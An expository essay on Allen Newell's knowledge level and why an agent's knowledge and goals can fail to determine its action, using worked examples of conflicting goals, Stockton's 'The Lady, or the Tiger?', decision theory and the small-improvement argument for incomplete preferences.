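# When an agent's knowledge and goals do not determine what it does: conflicting goals and the limits of prediction

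## Describing an agent by what it knows and what it wants

The knowledge level is a way of describing an agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) by what it knows, what it wants and what it can do, without describing how it works inside. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed it on 19 August 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) argued that people who build or study intelligent systems already use such descriptions constantly, and that the descriptions work. An observer who is told what an agent knows and wants can often, but not always, predict what it will do next.

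Newell's address dealt with confusion over the words "representation" and "knowledge". AI researchers in 1980 used "representation" fairly exactly, to mean the data structures in a program together with the procedures that read and write them. They used "knowledge" more loosely, to mean roughly whatever a representation has. A recent survey of the field by Ron Brachman and Brian Smith had drawn about eighty replies, and Newell saw no consensus in them on any question of substance. He proposed making knowledge a separate level in the hierarchy of system levels, which every computer scientist already knew. The idea was adopted slowly at first and then widely. Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level*, a retrospective that borrows Newell's title, counted 328 citations by May 2001, more than for any other paper Newell wrote.

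### System levels

Suppose a program adds one to a counter that stands at three. The programmer sees the machine evaluate an expression and change a variable from 3 to 4. A logic designer sees the bit pattern 00000011 travel from a register to an adder, and 00000100 come back. Each can describe the whole event without using the other's vocabulary.

Newell gave each such level four ingredients. The medium is what the system processes, and the components do the elementary processing. Laws of composition specify how a designer may join components into a system, and laws of behaviour specify how the system's behaviour depends on its components and their arrangement. The table compares two ordinary levels with the one he wanted to add. The register-transfer level is the upper part of the logic level, and "symbol level" is his other name for the program level.

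| | Register-transfer level | Symbol level | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | digital system | computer | agent |
| Medium | bit vectors | symbols and expressions | knowledge |
| Components | registers, functional units | memories, operations | goals, actions, a body |
| Laws of composition | transfer paths | designation, association | none |
| Laws of behaviour | logical operations | sequential interpretation | principle of rationality |

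Each level can be understood without the ones below it, which is why programmers don't need circuit theory. An engineer can also build each level from the one below. Newell insisted that the levels are facts about the physical world and not just a convenient way of talking, because only special kinds of circuits can be described in ones and zeros. The levels are still approximate. A fault at a lower level can have effects that a higher level cannot explain, as when a stack overflow leaves a variable with the wrong value (Basden's example).

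At ordinary levels, a complete description of a system, plus its initial and boundary conditions, also fixes what the system does at that level. For a program, the initial conditions are the contents of memory at the start, and the boundary conditions are the inputs that arrive while it runs. Someone with the program text, those contents and those inputs could work out the entire run on paper without knowing anything about the machine's voltages. The knowledge level lacks this property, and Newell calls this lack radical incompleteness.

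### Agents, goals and the principle of rationality

Newell placed the knowledge level directly above the symbol level. He offered it as a scientific hypothesis that might prove anything "from dead wrong to slightly askew". The system at this level is the agent, which has very little structure.

The agent has a body, through which it acts on its surroundings and they act on it. For simplicity, Newell treated the body as the set of actions the agent can take, and left out any further complexity. The agent also has knowledge, which has no size limit or format, and the agent never forgets anything it knows. If an observer writes this knowledge down as a set of sentences, the agent counts as knowing everything that follows from them. Finally, the agent has goals. A goal is itself a piece of knowledge about some state of affairs in the world, and differs from the rest only in that the agent strives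 to bring that state of affairs about.

A single law, the principle of rationality, connects an agent's knowledge, goals and actions. In its basic form, the principle is that an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

The principle does not specify a mechanism. Newell compared it with Fermat's principle in optics, that light takes the path of least time, which predicts a ray's route without following the physical process. The comparison is limited because Fermat's principle picks out an extreme value, while Newell's has no notion of a best action and only links knowing that an action works to selecting it.

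Newell then used the principle to define knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle. He admitted that this might look backwards, and defended it by returning to the situation in which people actually talk about what others know.

### How an observer predicts

One of his examples is a remark by someone waiting at a restaurant: she knows where the place is and said she would come, so why isn't she here? The speaker has ascribed to the absent friend a goal (to be at the restaurant) and some knowledge (where it is). Of all the things the friend could do, travelling there leads to the goal, so the speaker expects her to come. The speaker reached this conclusion knowing nothing about the friend's brain, and was confident enough in it to be puzzled when she didn't arrive. The natural explanations for her absence also concern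 what she knows and wants. Perhaps she didn't know that the trains had stopped, or perhaps she no longer wants to come.

The observer temporarily adopts the agent's goals, looks at the world they share, and works out what to do, then treats the answer as a prediction instead of acting on it. The observer doesn't need a theory of how the agent thinks, because they use their own thinking instead.

Newell described an agent and an observer with different symbol systems. The agent's system, S, lets it act as if it had knowledge K and goals G. The observer's system, S′, can calculate what anything with K and G would do. S and S′ may have nothing in common internally, and neither contains a physical object that is the knowledge.

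Newell used a chess position to explain why we can't just say that S is the knowledge. Winning might depend on whether the queen can take the pawn now, on the next move, if the bishop moves, or if the rook is ever captured. The list of facts that might matter is endless, and an observer who has not looked inside the player cannot tell where that player's list will stop. So the observer credits the player with knowing whatever the position and the rules imply, and assumes that the player's processing will find the facts it needs.

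That assumption is generous, and it often fails in everyday life. It works for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures. It works badly for predicting whether they still remember a telephone number they looked up a minute ago, or what they will make of a new set of mathematical axioms after a short time with them. In practice, people supplement the description with rough ideas about mental processing, and allow for forgetting, hurry and stress. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, later used this shortfall to measure intelligence, calling a system intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system. Perfect intelligence would then require having no internal resource limits, which is impossible for a physical machine deciding over a wide enough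 range of goals.

### What the description is good for

We often have to describe people by what they know and want, because nobody understands the brain well enough to predict from its workings whether someone will keep a dinner appointment. This kind of description is useful for machines because a designer can say what a program must know before anyone has decided how the program will work. Newell noticed that his colleagues talked this way all the time. They would say that a table "holds" the knowledge of how neighbouring speech sounds affect one another, even though the procedures to use the table did not yet exist. They would also say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, meaning that no amount of processing by the program as it stood would produce the right move.

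Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, examined this habit as a two-step research method. The scientist first interprets a system as a rational being with knowledge and goals, then infers what mechanisms could realise them. Kirsh thought the method promising for vision and muscular co-ordination, where the task is well bounded. He doubted that it would help much in explaining deliberation, because too many things might matter when a person deliberates.

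Some current AI systems store part of this description as text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, programs that are built around a large language model and keep files of their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. In one well-known design, each agent starts with a written backstory that includes an occupation, relationships and goals, and the model forms plans to promote those goals based on the recorded beliefs. An observer can read the files and make a fair guess at what the agent will do without understanding the model's internal computation. In Newell's terms, though, the files are still symbol-level objects. The agent's knowledge is what the whole system can extract from them, which can't be determined from the text alone.

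Whether such guesses succeed is a question for measurement. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes criteria for judging when talk of belief and desire helps to predict an AI agent. It makes the ascription of beliefs depend on how well the agent manages its context and its history of interaction, and the ascription of desires on how well it revises its course within a session. A low score is a sign that the description will predict little. (The proposal uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term, the intentional stance, for an outlook very close to Newell's.)

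### Simon and the ant

Newell claimed little originality. He credited the practice of AI and the work of his long-time collaborator Herbert Simon on adaptive systems, which fit their behaviour to their surroundings in pursuit of some end. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996), which grew out of lectures from 1968, gives the example of a business known only to maximise profit. An economist can often predict how the firm will change its prices after a new sales tax, without detailed assumptions about how its managers make decisions. In the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon describes an ant crossing a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but most of the complexity comes from the dunes and pebbles. Another small creature heading for the same home might well leave a very similar track.

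Simon also saw a limit to this approach. In ordinary use a bridge is simply a level surface for vehicles, and we learn what it is made of only when it is overloaded. When a system is under strain, its inner workings show in its behavior, and its purpose and surroundings are no longer enough to predict it.

### Preferences and utility functions

Newell wrote about goals, but economists and decision theorists mostly work with preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. An agent comparing X and Y may prefer X, prefer Y, or be indifferent, meaning that it ranks them as exactly equal.

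Preferences are complete if one of those three holds for every pair of options. This requirement is stronger than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) raises the question of whether an agent should be able to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty, which is harder than comparing investment portfolios. Whether preferences are complete also depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice, which makes preferences complete automatically, because the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and on that view someone can choose without having ranked the options.

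A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for options ranked equally. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. They are transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. Both conditions are necessary because numbers put all the options in a single order, with ties allowed.

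Numbers of this sort carry only the order. To express how much more an agent likes one thing than another, decision theorists bring in lotteries. Take someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1. Now offer a lottery between those two, and adjust the odds until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's value is

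¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾.

The sum on the left, each prize's value weighted by its probability, is the lottery's expected utility. The end points of the scale are arbitrary, but Bangkok's relative position between them is fixed. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, for example, Bangkok is 4. According to orthodox decision theory, an agent should prefer the option with the highest expected utility.

An observer who knew an agent's utility function and its beliefs about the odds could calculate its choice, at least when no two options tied for first place and the agent followed the theory. The same entry reports the standard, though contested, view that beliefs and desires completely determine an agent's choices. Newell's basic principle assumes much less. It requires the agent to have some goals and some knowledge of which actions reach them, but not to have ranked anything.

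## Where the rule for choosing an action stops giving an answer

An agent that has ranked nothing is still easy to predict if it has one goal and knows of only one action that leads to it, because it takes that action. But most agents have several goals and know several ways of reaching each, and then the principle of rationality doesn't single out an action. Newell therefore added further principles, each for cases the earlier ones left open. He took these from game theory and decision theory, covering just enough of them to show where that work was heading. He thought that no principle, including any found later, would always determine the action.

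### The selected set

For Newell, selecting an action only makes it a candidate, whereas in ordinary English someone who selects an action goes on to do it. The candidates form the selected set, and further principles can remove actions from it. If one action remains, an observer can predict it, but if several remain, the observer can predict only that the agent will do one of them.

Physical limits affect which actions an agent selects only through what the agent knows about them, so the selected set can include an impossible action. Suppose a traveller wants to get to the station and hasn't noticed that her bicycle has a flat tyre. Cycling is in her selected set, even though she can't ride far on that tyre. Once she sees the tyre, cycling is no longer in the set.

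Under Newell's principle of the equipotence of acceptable actions, if an agent knows that two actions both lead to its goal, it selects both. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, imagines a hungry agent named Garfield who comes across several refrigerators. As far as Garfield knows, opening any of them would get him fed, so opening each one is in the set of selected actions. An observer can predict that he will open at least one and eat the contents, but not which one he will open first. A refrigerator across town is as good as the one next to him, because Newell's principle includes no preference for methods that take less time or effort.

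He dealt with efficiency by treating it as another goal, which brings in the preference for joint goal satisfaction. For an agent with two goals, take the set of actions selected for each and keep only the actions that appear in both. If S(g) stands for the actions that the agent knows will lead to goal g, the set for two goals together is their intersection:

S(g₁) ∩ S(g₂).

Newell's reason was that achieving both goals is better than achieving either alone. He thought this principle would settle many cases that equipotence leaves open, because agents often have general goals such as saving effort, saving money or doing things simply. Garfield wants food and would also rather not walk far, so he opens the nearest refrigerator.

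That last step depends on a charitable reading of Newell. Lying still saves Garfield the most effort, but it won't feed him. If the goal of saving effort selects only the least tiring action of all, its set has no action in common with the set for eating, and the intersection is empty. Newell presumably meant the least tiring of the actions that already serve the main goal. Even then, the principle only works when the sets overlap.

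### Three goals and an empty intersection

Take the traveller again, with her tyre repaired. It is raining, and she wants to catch a train, post a parcel on the way and stay dry. She can take a taxi, cycle or walk. The taxi and the bicycle are both fast enough for the train. A cyclist or a walker can stop at the postbox, but the taxi goes by another road. Only the taxi has a roof. Her three sets are:

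S(train) = {taxi, bicycle}

S(parcel) = {bicycle, walking}

S(dry) = {taxi}

On a fine day she would have only the train and the parcel to think about, and

{taxi, bicycle} ∩ {bicycle, walking} = {bicycle}.

Anyone who knew her goals could predict that she would cycle. The rain adds the third set:

{bicycle} ∩ {taxi} = ∅.

No action serves all three goals, so the principle, read literally, does not select any action for her. She will still do something, even if she only stands in the hall until the train has gone.

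Newell's reason for the principle rules out walking, which the formula does not. If achieving two goals is better than achieving only one of them, then cycling is better than walking, because the cyclist posts the parcel and catches the train as well. It is harder to choose between the taxi and the bicycle.

| | Catches the train | Posts the parcel | Stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | yes | no | yes |
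| Bicycle | yes | yes | no |
| Walking | no | yes | no |

The taxi and the bicycle each achieve two of the traveller's three goals, so counting goals doesn't decide between them. The taxi lets her catch the train and keep her coat dry, while the bicycle lets her catch the train and post the parcel. Nothing in her knowledge or goals favours one pair over the other.

Her goals conflict partly because of the transport available. A taxi that passed a postbox would let her achieve them all. Newell also had in mind cases where two goals exclude each other whatever the agent does. For example, someone may want to spend this evening alone and also want to spend it with friends, and no additional option would let them do both.

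### Goal preferences

To deal with both kinds of clash, Newell let the agent have goal preferences. An agent has a goal preference when it prefers one state of affairs to another and does not derive that preference from a further goal that both would serve.

Suppose the traveller would rather stay dry than post the parcel. The taxi and the bicycle both get her to the train, and they differ only in that the taxi keeps her dry and the bicycle lets her post the parcel. She therefore takes the taxi. If she would rather post the parcel, she cycles. One added preference is enough here, but it has to be between the two goals on which the options differ. Caring most about catching the train would not help her choose, because both options get her there.

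The condition about a further goal separates goal preferences from ordinary planning. If she wants to stay dry for a job interview, and the parcel contains a reference for the same job, she can ask whether arriving dry or delivering the reference on time would help her chances more. She may be able to answer from what she knows about employers, which is ordinary means-ends reasoning. A goal preference applies when such reasoning doesn't settle the choice and she would simply rather be dry.

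Preferences between single goals soon run out too. Say one action would achieve goals A and B, and another would achieve C and D. The agent prefers A to C, which favours the first action, and D to B, which favours the second. To choose, it needs a preference between the two pairs. An agent with ten goals has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of goals that an action might achieve, and it would need a ranking that covered whichever of them turned up. An agent could have such a ranking, but nothing about having goals guarantees one. (Newell knew that utility functions supply it. In a footnote he objected that they do so by specifying every choice in advance, without connecting actions to goals through knowledge.)

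### Rules for risk

So far, the traveller has known exactly what each action would achieve. Newell pointed out that real agents often don't, because the outcome may depend on chance, or the action may be the first move in a sequence that depends on what other agents do. He mentioned calculating expected values and minimising the greatest possible loss as ways of extending the principle to these cases.

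These two rules can disagree. Forget the parcel and the rain for a moment, and suppose that the traveller only wants to reach her destination with as little delay as possible. If the roads are clear, the taxi gets her there on time. If there's a traffic jam, it gets her there 60 minutes late. The bicycle makes her 20 minutes late in either case, and she puts the chance of a jam at one in four. Her expected delay by taxi is

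¾ × 0 + ¼ × 60 = 15 minutes,

against 20 by bicycle. By the expected-value rule she takes the taxi. But the worst that can happen in the taxi is an hour's delay, and the worst on the bicycle is 20 minutes, so an agent who minimises the greatest loss will cycle. The principle of rationality doesn't determine which rule she uses.

Neither rule would help her with the original problem. To include the rain in the calculation again, she would have to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as getting soaked. If she could do that for all her goals, she would already have ranked them and resolved the conflict before considering any probabilities.

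All of this also assumes that the agent's knowledge is consistent. Dietterich's Garfield knows that refrigerators contain food and that unplugged ones don't, so his knowledge becomes contradictory when he sees an unplugged refrigerator. Newell credits an agent with everything that follows from what it knows, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Garfield therefore "knows" that opening this refrigerator will feed him, and also that standing on his head will. Every action belongs to every selected set. This problem comes from what Garfield takes to be true, and it could arise even if he had only one goal.

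### The lady or the tiger

Newell also made his case by retelling Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a half-barbaric king tries accused men in a public arena. The accused must open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a hungry tiger, which kills him and so proves him guilty. Behind the other is a lady chosen to suit his age and rank, and he marries her immediately as a reward for his innocence, even if he already has a wife.

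The king learns that a young courtier is his daughter's lover, and sends him to the arena. The princess uses gold and willpower to find out which door hides the tiger. She also learns that the lady is one of the loveliest women at court, whom she hates and has seen, or thinks she has seen, exchanging glances with her lover. On the day of the trial the young man looks up at her. She moves her right hand slightly to the right, and he walks straight to the right-hand door and opens it. (Newell remembered the signal as a nod.) Stockton leaves his readers to decide what came out. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, he wrote the first version to provoke discussion at a literary party, then expanded it for *Century*, which published it in 1882.

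We can predict much of this story from what the characters know and want. The lover knows the princess well enough to be sure that she will have discovered the secret of the doors, and he is right. We can also predict that he will follow her signal, since he wants to live and trusts her. The only thing we can't predict is which door she will point to.

She has two goals. She wants her lover to live, and she wants her rival not to have him.

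S(he lives) = {point to the lady's door}

S(the rival does not have him) = {point to the tiger's door}

No action belongs to both sets. She could also keep still, but that belongs to neither set, because he would then have to guess and she wouldn't know which of her goals she was serving.

The princess is worse off than the traveller, whose remaining options both got her to the train. The two doors have nothing in common, and each defeats the goal that the other serves. Counting goals fails here too, because the result depends on how an observer divides them up, and dividing them differently changes nothing about the princess. Stockton gives her other concerns. She can't bear the thought of the tiger's fangs or of the wedding, and she wonders whether her lover might do better to die at once and wait for her in the next world. If we make each of these a separate goal, the lady's door serves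 two and the tiger's door serves three. But someone else could treat the wedding as part of losing him to the rival, and then each door would serve two.

Her knowledge of the doors doesn't determine which action she takes. Before she learned their secret, she knew of no signal that would serve either goal, so both her sets were empty. Learning it added an action to each set, and she then had to choose between them.

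### The argument, premise by premise

Newell drew his conclusion from the story in a few sentences. With the steps separated, the argument runs as follows.

1. A knowledge-level description contains only an agent's knowledge, its goals and its possible actions.
2. An agent's goals need not be compatible.
3. When they are incompatible, the agent need not have any higher principle that resolves the conflict.
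4. So there need not be any state of knowledge that determines what the agent will do.

Premise 1 is true by definition, because it restates what the knowledge level is. Premise 2 is hard to deny. Dietterich's Garfield, for example, wants to eat and also wants as much sleep as possible, and the principle of rationality doesn't determine which goal he will act on at a given moment. The dispute is over premise 3. A critic may reply that the princess has a preference that we don't know. Newell rejected the idea that the fault was in his model, saying that "the dilemma belongs to the princess, not to the scientist."

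The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also requires Newell to assume that extra knowledge couldn't replace the missing principle. He doesn't argue for this separately, but his definitions nearly establish it. Knowledge about the world affects an agent's choice by changing which actions belong to which sets, and this can end a conflict. If the princess learned that the keeper had drugged the tiger, pointing to the tiger's door would save her lover from both death and the wedding, so the intersection of her two sets would no longer be empty. But the keeper may not have drugged it, and if no fact of this kind exists, her two sets will still have no action in common however much she learns about the arena.

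If she learned that killing a man out of jealousy is wrong, this moral fact would influence her in Newell's scheme only if she had the goal of doing what is right. That goal would be one more among her goals, and she would still need a reason to put it first.

These premises say only what agents need not have, so the conclusion is about what is possible, and a single coherent case is enough to establish it. Newell also made the stronger claim that the knowledge-level description often fails to predict behaviour, and he chose the term "radical incompleteness" because he thought whole ranges of behaviour might be beyond it. A story about one princess can't show how common such failures are, and neither can an argument about what agents need not have.

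### What the argument leaves open

Newell accepted that the princess does act, but denied only that we can infer from this that a knowledge-level description covers how she resolved her dilemma. In Stockton's story, she decides after days and nights of deliberation and doesn't hesitate when the moment comes.

The princess's choice could still have a cause, and a complete description at a lower level could still determine what she does. Two princesses could have exactly the same knowledge, goals and possible actions, but slightly different brains. Physical law could then determine that one moves towards the lady's door and the other towards the tiger's. Their knowledge-level descriptions would be identical, and compatible with either movement.

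List (2014), in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise*, generalizes this structure. In a deterministic world, each complete physical state allows only one future. The state of an agent and its surroundings is less detailed, so it can be consistent with several futures in which the agent does different things. List uses this to argue that free will and determinism are compatible. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that his model is formally consistent but argue that it falls short philosophically. Newell's claim about the princess needs only the formal consistency, so it can be right even if List is wrong about free will.

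Newell regarded this indeterminacy as one of the surprising features of the knowledge level, since the levels below don't share it. Basden, in the companion paper to his retrospective, doubts that the contrast is so sharp. He describes a program that stores a value in a variable, releases the memory that held it, and reads the variable again after other programs have used that memory. A programmer who thinks only in terms of variables and values can't explain why the value has changed. So descriptions at the symbol level can be incomplete too. But Basden's example depends on a mistake that a programmer can correct, since the program reads memory it has already released. The princess's goals would still clash if every part of her were working perfectly.

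Basden also worries that the knowledge level becomes redundant if observers have to keep adding details from the symbol level, especially since Newell gives no way to estimate how much to add. But some predictions need no such details, such as what the traveller will do on a fine day or that the lover will walk to the right-hand door. The complaint would be fair if every prediction needed them. According to Basden's retrospective, Newell later graded levels by strength and called a level weak if considerations from lower levels help determine what happens next.

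### Conflict and limited processing

Newell introduced the term "radical incompleteness" right after the story of the princess. A few pages later he used it again for a different problem, limited processing. People forget telephone numbers, for example, and don't draw every inference that their knowledge supports.

It was a mistake to treat limited processing and unresolved conflict between goals as the same problem. When an agent's processing is limited, an observer can derive a definite prediction from its knowledge and goals, but the prediction turns out to be wrong. In an unresolved conflict, the observer can't derive a single prediction. Basden illustrates limited processing with a chess novice who has learned all the rules. The novice has the same knowledge, in Newell's sense, as an expert, because whatever makes a move good follows from the rules and the position. Both players want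 to win, so an observer who relied on their knowledge and goals would expect the same brilliant chess from both. The observer would be wrong about the novice, even though the novice has no conflict of goals.

One way to separate the two is to imagine that the agent has unlimited time and memory for choosing its actions. Dietterich defined a version of the knowledge level on this assumption, although his purpose was to study learning. He applied it to a program that judges whether one object can safely go on top of another. At first the program answers by constructing a proof from a general theory, which is slow. After training on examples, it uses a quick rule that compares volume times density for the two objects. By Dietterich's definition, the program has gained no knowledge, because with enough time it could have answered all the same questions before the training.

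Perfect prediction would not help the princess choose. Even if she could trace every consequence of each signal and knew exactly what she was giving up either way, her two sets of actions would still have none in common.

This also helps with Basden's complaint that Newell wavers over the princess. On his reading, the story suggests that her choice is really open, but the explanation seems to imply that it only appears open because observers don't know the algorithms in her head. Basden connects this with the problem of undrawn inferences, since an observer can't tell which consequences of her knowledge she has worked out. For the telephone number and the chess novice, the observer's missing information is indeed about memory and processing. Newell thought that a lower-level description would cover the princess's act too. But her difficulty doesn't come from failing to draw an inference,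 and an observer who knew all her inferences would still not have a ranking of her goals.

From the inside, the two can feel the same. Imagine that the traveller knows that taxis to the station always go along Mill Road, and also knows that there is a postbox on Mill Road, but hasn't put these facts together. She stands in the hall and agonises over whether to get wet or leave the parcel behind. Newell's description credits her with the inference, so the taxi joins the set for posting the parcel, and

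{taxi, bicycle} ∩ {taxi, bicycle, walking} ∩ {taxi} = {taxi}.

An observer would predict that she will take the taxi and ask the driver to stop. If she cycles and gets soaked, the prediction was wrong, but it would have been right if she had thought for another minute. If the taxi's route really has no postbox, the intersection will stay empty however long she thinks.

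## Conflict distinguished from indifference, ignorance and uncertainty

If no taxi passes a postbox, the traveller's goals rank cycling above walking but don't determine the choice between the taxi and the bicycle. This difference depends on what having a goal implies about an agent's preferences.

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) sought a basis in decision theory for Newell's kind of analysis. They worked on AI planners, programs that look for a series of actions leading to a stated goal. Their example of a hungry monkey shows that an agent with a goal need not prefer every outcome in which it achieves the goal to every outcome in which it doesn't. The monkey wants bananas, but it might prefer going without them and winning the state lottery ten years later to getting them after a long wait and then slipping on a peel.

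They therefore treated a goal as a preference with all else equal. A state of affairs is one of an agent's goals if the agent always finds an outcome with it at least as good as an otherwise identical outcome without it, and sometimes better.

### Two goals and four outcomes

Suppose an agent has two goals, G₁ and G₂, and cares about nothing else. There are four possible outcomes: it achieves both goals, only G₁, only G₂, or neither. To keep things simple, suppose also that achieving a goal always makes an outcome better when all else is equal. The definition then ranks each pair of outcomes that differ in exactly one goal:

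both > only G₁

both > only G₂

only G₁ > neither

only G₂ > neither

By transitivity, "both" ranks above "neither". The only remaining pair is "only G₁" and "only G₂". These outcomes differ in both goals, so all else is not equal and the definition doesn't apply.

We can check this by writing down complete rankings that fit the two goals, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| | Both | Only G₁ | Only G₂ | Neither |
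|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second agent | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Third agent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three agents have the same goals, so an observer who knew only those goals couldn't tell the agents apart, and therefore couldn't predict what any of them would do when it could achieve only one goal. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that, in general, goals are compatible with ranking either of two outcomes first unless one outcome achieves every goal that the other does and the two are otherwise alike.

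The share of outcome pairs that the goals leave unranked grows quickly as goals are added. With ten goals, there are 523,776 pairs, and the goals rank 58,025 of them, or about 11 per cent.

The same paper shows that under the stronger reading, where any outcome with a goal is at least as good as any outcome without it, the agent must rank "only G₁" and "only G₂" exactly equal. "Only G₁" is at least as good as "only G₂" because it includes G₁ and the other doesn't, and the same argument applied to G₂ gives the reverse. On this reading, the princess would have to be indifferent between her lover's death and his marriage to her rival, simply because she had two goals.

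Wellman and Doyle say that ranking the remaining pairs would require knowing how strongly the agent prefers each competing goal and how the goals interact. Strength is enough when there are only two goals, but with more, interactions matter too. Staying dry might matter a great deal to the traveller if she catches the train, and hardly at all if she misses it and goes home to change.

They also found that what counts as a goal can depend on how we describe the outcomes. For example, someone may prefer to wear a raincoat when she is out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. If we describe outcomes by whether she is wearing a raincoat and whether she is out in the rain, neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal. If we describe them by whether she is dry, she has an ordinary goal, which is to be dry, even though her preferences are the same.

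Wellman and Doyle assume that the agent has a complete ranking, which its goals only partly describe. On that assumption, the princess ranks the two doors, but an observer who knows only her goals doesn't know the ranking. Doyle and colleagues don't assume this; they allow the agent's own preferences to have gaps. Their mathematics works either way, so we can't use it to determine whether the princess's preferences have gaps.

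### Four situations that resemble a conflict

In an unresolved conflict, no action serves all the agent's goals, and nothing in its knowledge or goals ranks the alternatives. An agent may also hesitate because it has two equally good ways to reach one goal, because it is indifferent, because it doesn't know what its actions will lead to, or because it doesn't know its own preferences.

Buridan's ass is the traditional example of two equally good means to one goal. The ass stands between two equally good bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. In a conflict, the agent would have to give up something it wants, but the ass gives up nothing it wants by eating either bale, since both are in its selected set. We can predict that a sensible ass would be fed, though not which bale it would eat, whereas with the princess we can't even predict whether her lover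 will live. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), John Broome blames the starvation on a failure of the ass's rationality, arguing that a rational agent doesn't have to think one option better before choosing it.

Indifference can also arise when two goals clash, as long as the agent ranks the outcomes exactly equal. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, imagines someone who can rescue only one of two cats from a burning house. She loses something whichever cat she saves, so the loss doesn't distinguish her indifference from a conflict. Improving one option slightly tests for indifference. If she is indifferent, learning that one cat is slightly more likely to survive will settle her choice.

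Williams gives a clearer contrast. A donor has chosen a charity and is deciding whether to pay by Visa or Mastercard. If Visa offers to add half a per cent to the donation, she should obviously use Visa. Now suppose someone owes an acquaintance money when an urgent need arises in her home village, and she can't both repay the loan and help. If Visa adds half a per cent to whatever she sends the village, she is as torn as before.

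Uncertainty is easier to recognise, at least in principle, because the difficulty goes away once the agent knows exactly what each action will bring. Someone who only wants to make money, and can't decide whether to invest in a start-up, would decide at once if she knew how the company would do. In Stockton's story, the lover and the princess are looking at the same two doors. The lover is uncertain, since he would know what to do if he knew where the tiger was. The princess still has to choose even though she knows where it is, because she has a conflict.

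Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, distinguish research on choices whose results depend on unknown states of the world from research on choices between known options that differ in several respects. In their example of the second kind, a gardener knows the taste, yield and price of every vegetable she could plant, but may still be unable to rank a cheap, dull vegetable against a delicious one that costs more.

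An agent may also have a settled preference without knowing it. For example, a woman can't say whether she would rather work alone or in a team. She then looks back over several years and notices that she has always volunteered for the solitary jobs and enjoyed them more. She has found out what she already preferred, without learning anything new about either kind of work or acquiring a new goal. The test for this is therefore to give the agent more evidence about itself while keeping everything else the same.

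This test is hard to apply because thinking about a choice can create a preference as well as reveal one. If the woman had no preference before, she might form one while looking back and believe she had discovered it. Checking whether her preference is stable can help. Cailloux and Destercke count someone as preferring one option to another only if the attraction lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in context. If her answer changes whenever someone rewords the question, she probably had no settled preference to discover. But a stable answer doesn't show that she had the preference when she chose, because one she formed last week could also be stable now.

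### The small-improvement argument

The test for indifference is also the basis of the best-known argument that preferences can be incomplete. The philosopher Ruth Chang named it the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage had already hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

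Suppose a donor has a box of goods to give away, and wants to support the arts and to help homeless people. Score each possible gift by how much it would do for the arts and then by how much it would do for the homeless:

X = (10, 0)

Y = (0, 10)

X⁺ = (11, 0)

X and X⁺ go to an arts charity, and Y goes to a shelter. The ten for X and the ten for Y are on different scales, so they don't make X and Y equal, any more than ten metres equals ten kilograms.

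1. The donor doesn't prefer X to Y, and she doesn't prefer Y to X.
2. She prefers X⁺ to X, because it does more for the arts and just as much for the homeless.
3. She doesn't prefer X⁺ to Y.
4. If she ranked X and Y exactly equal, she would prefer X⁺ to Y, because she prefers it to X.
5. This contradicts step 3, so she doesn't rank X and Y equal.

The agent does not prefer X to Y or Y to X, and she does not rank them equal, so her preferences are incomplete. Options related in this way are incomparable.

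Only step 2 follows from her goals. Another donor with the same two goals might care so much about the arts that she preferred X to Y, which would make step 1 false. The argument therefore works only if steps 1 and 3 are true of someone, and its defenders try to supply familiar cases. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career still wouldn't be the better choice. Andersson and Herlitz use a choice between a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul, which a better meal on the flight to Reykjavik wouldn't settle.

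One objection is that people in these cases may simply be unsure how they rank the options. Suppose the donor does rank everything on one scale, with X worth 10 and X⁺ worth 11, but can tell only that Y is worth between 9 and 12. She would say that she couldn't choose between X and Y, and that improving X to X⁺ didn't help. So being torn doesn't establish steps 1 and 3, because someone with a complete ranking could be torn in the same way.

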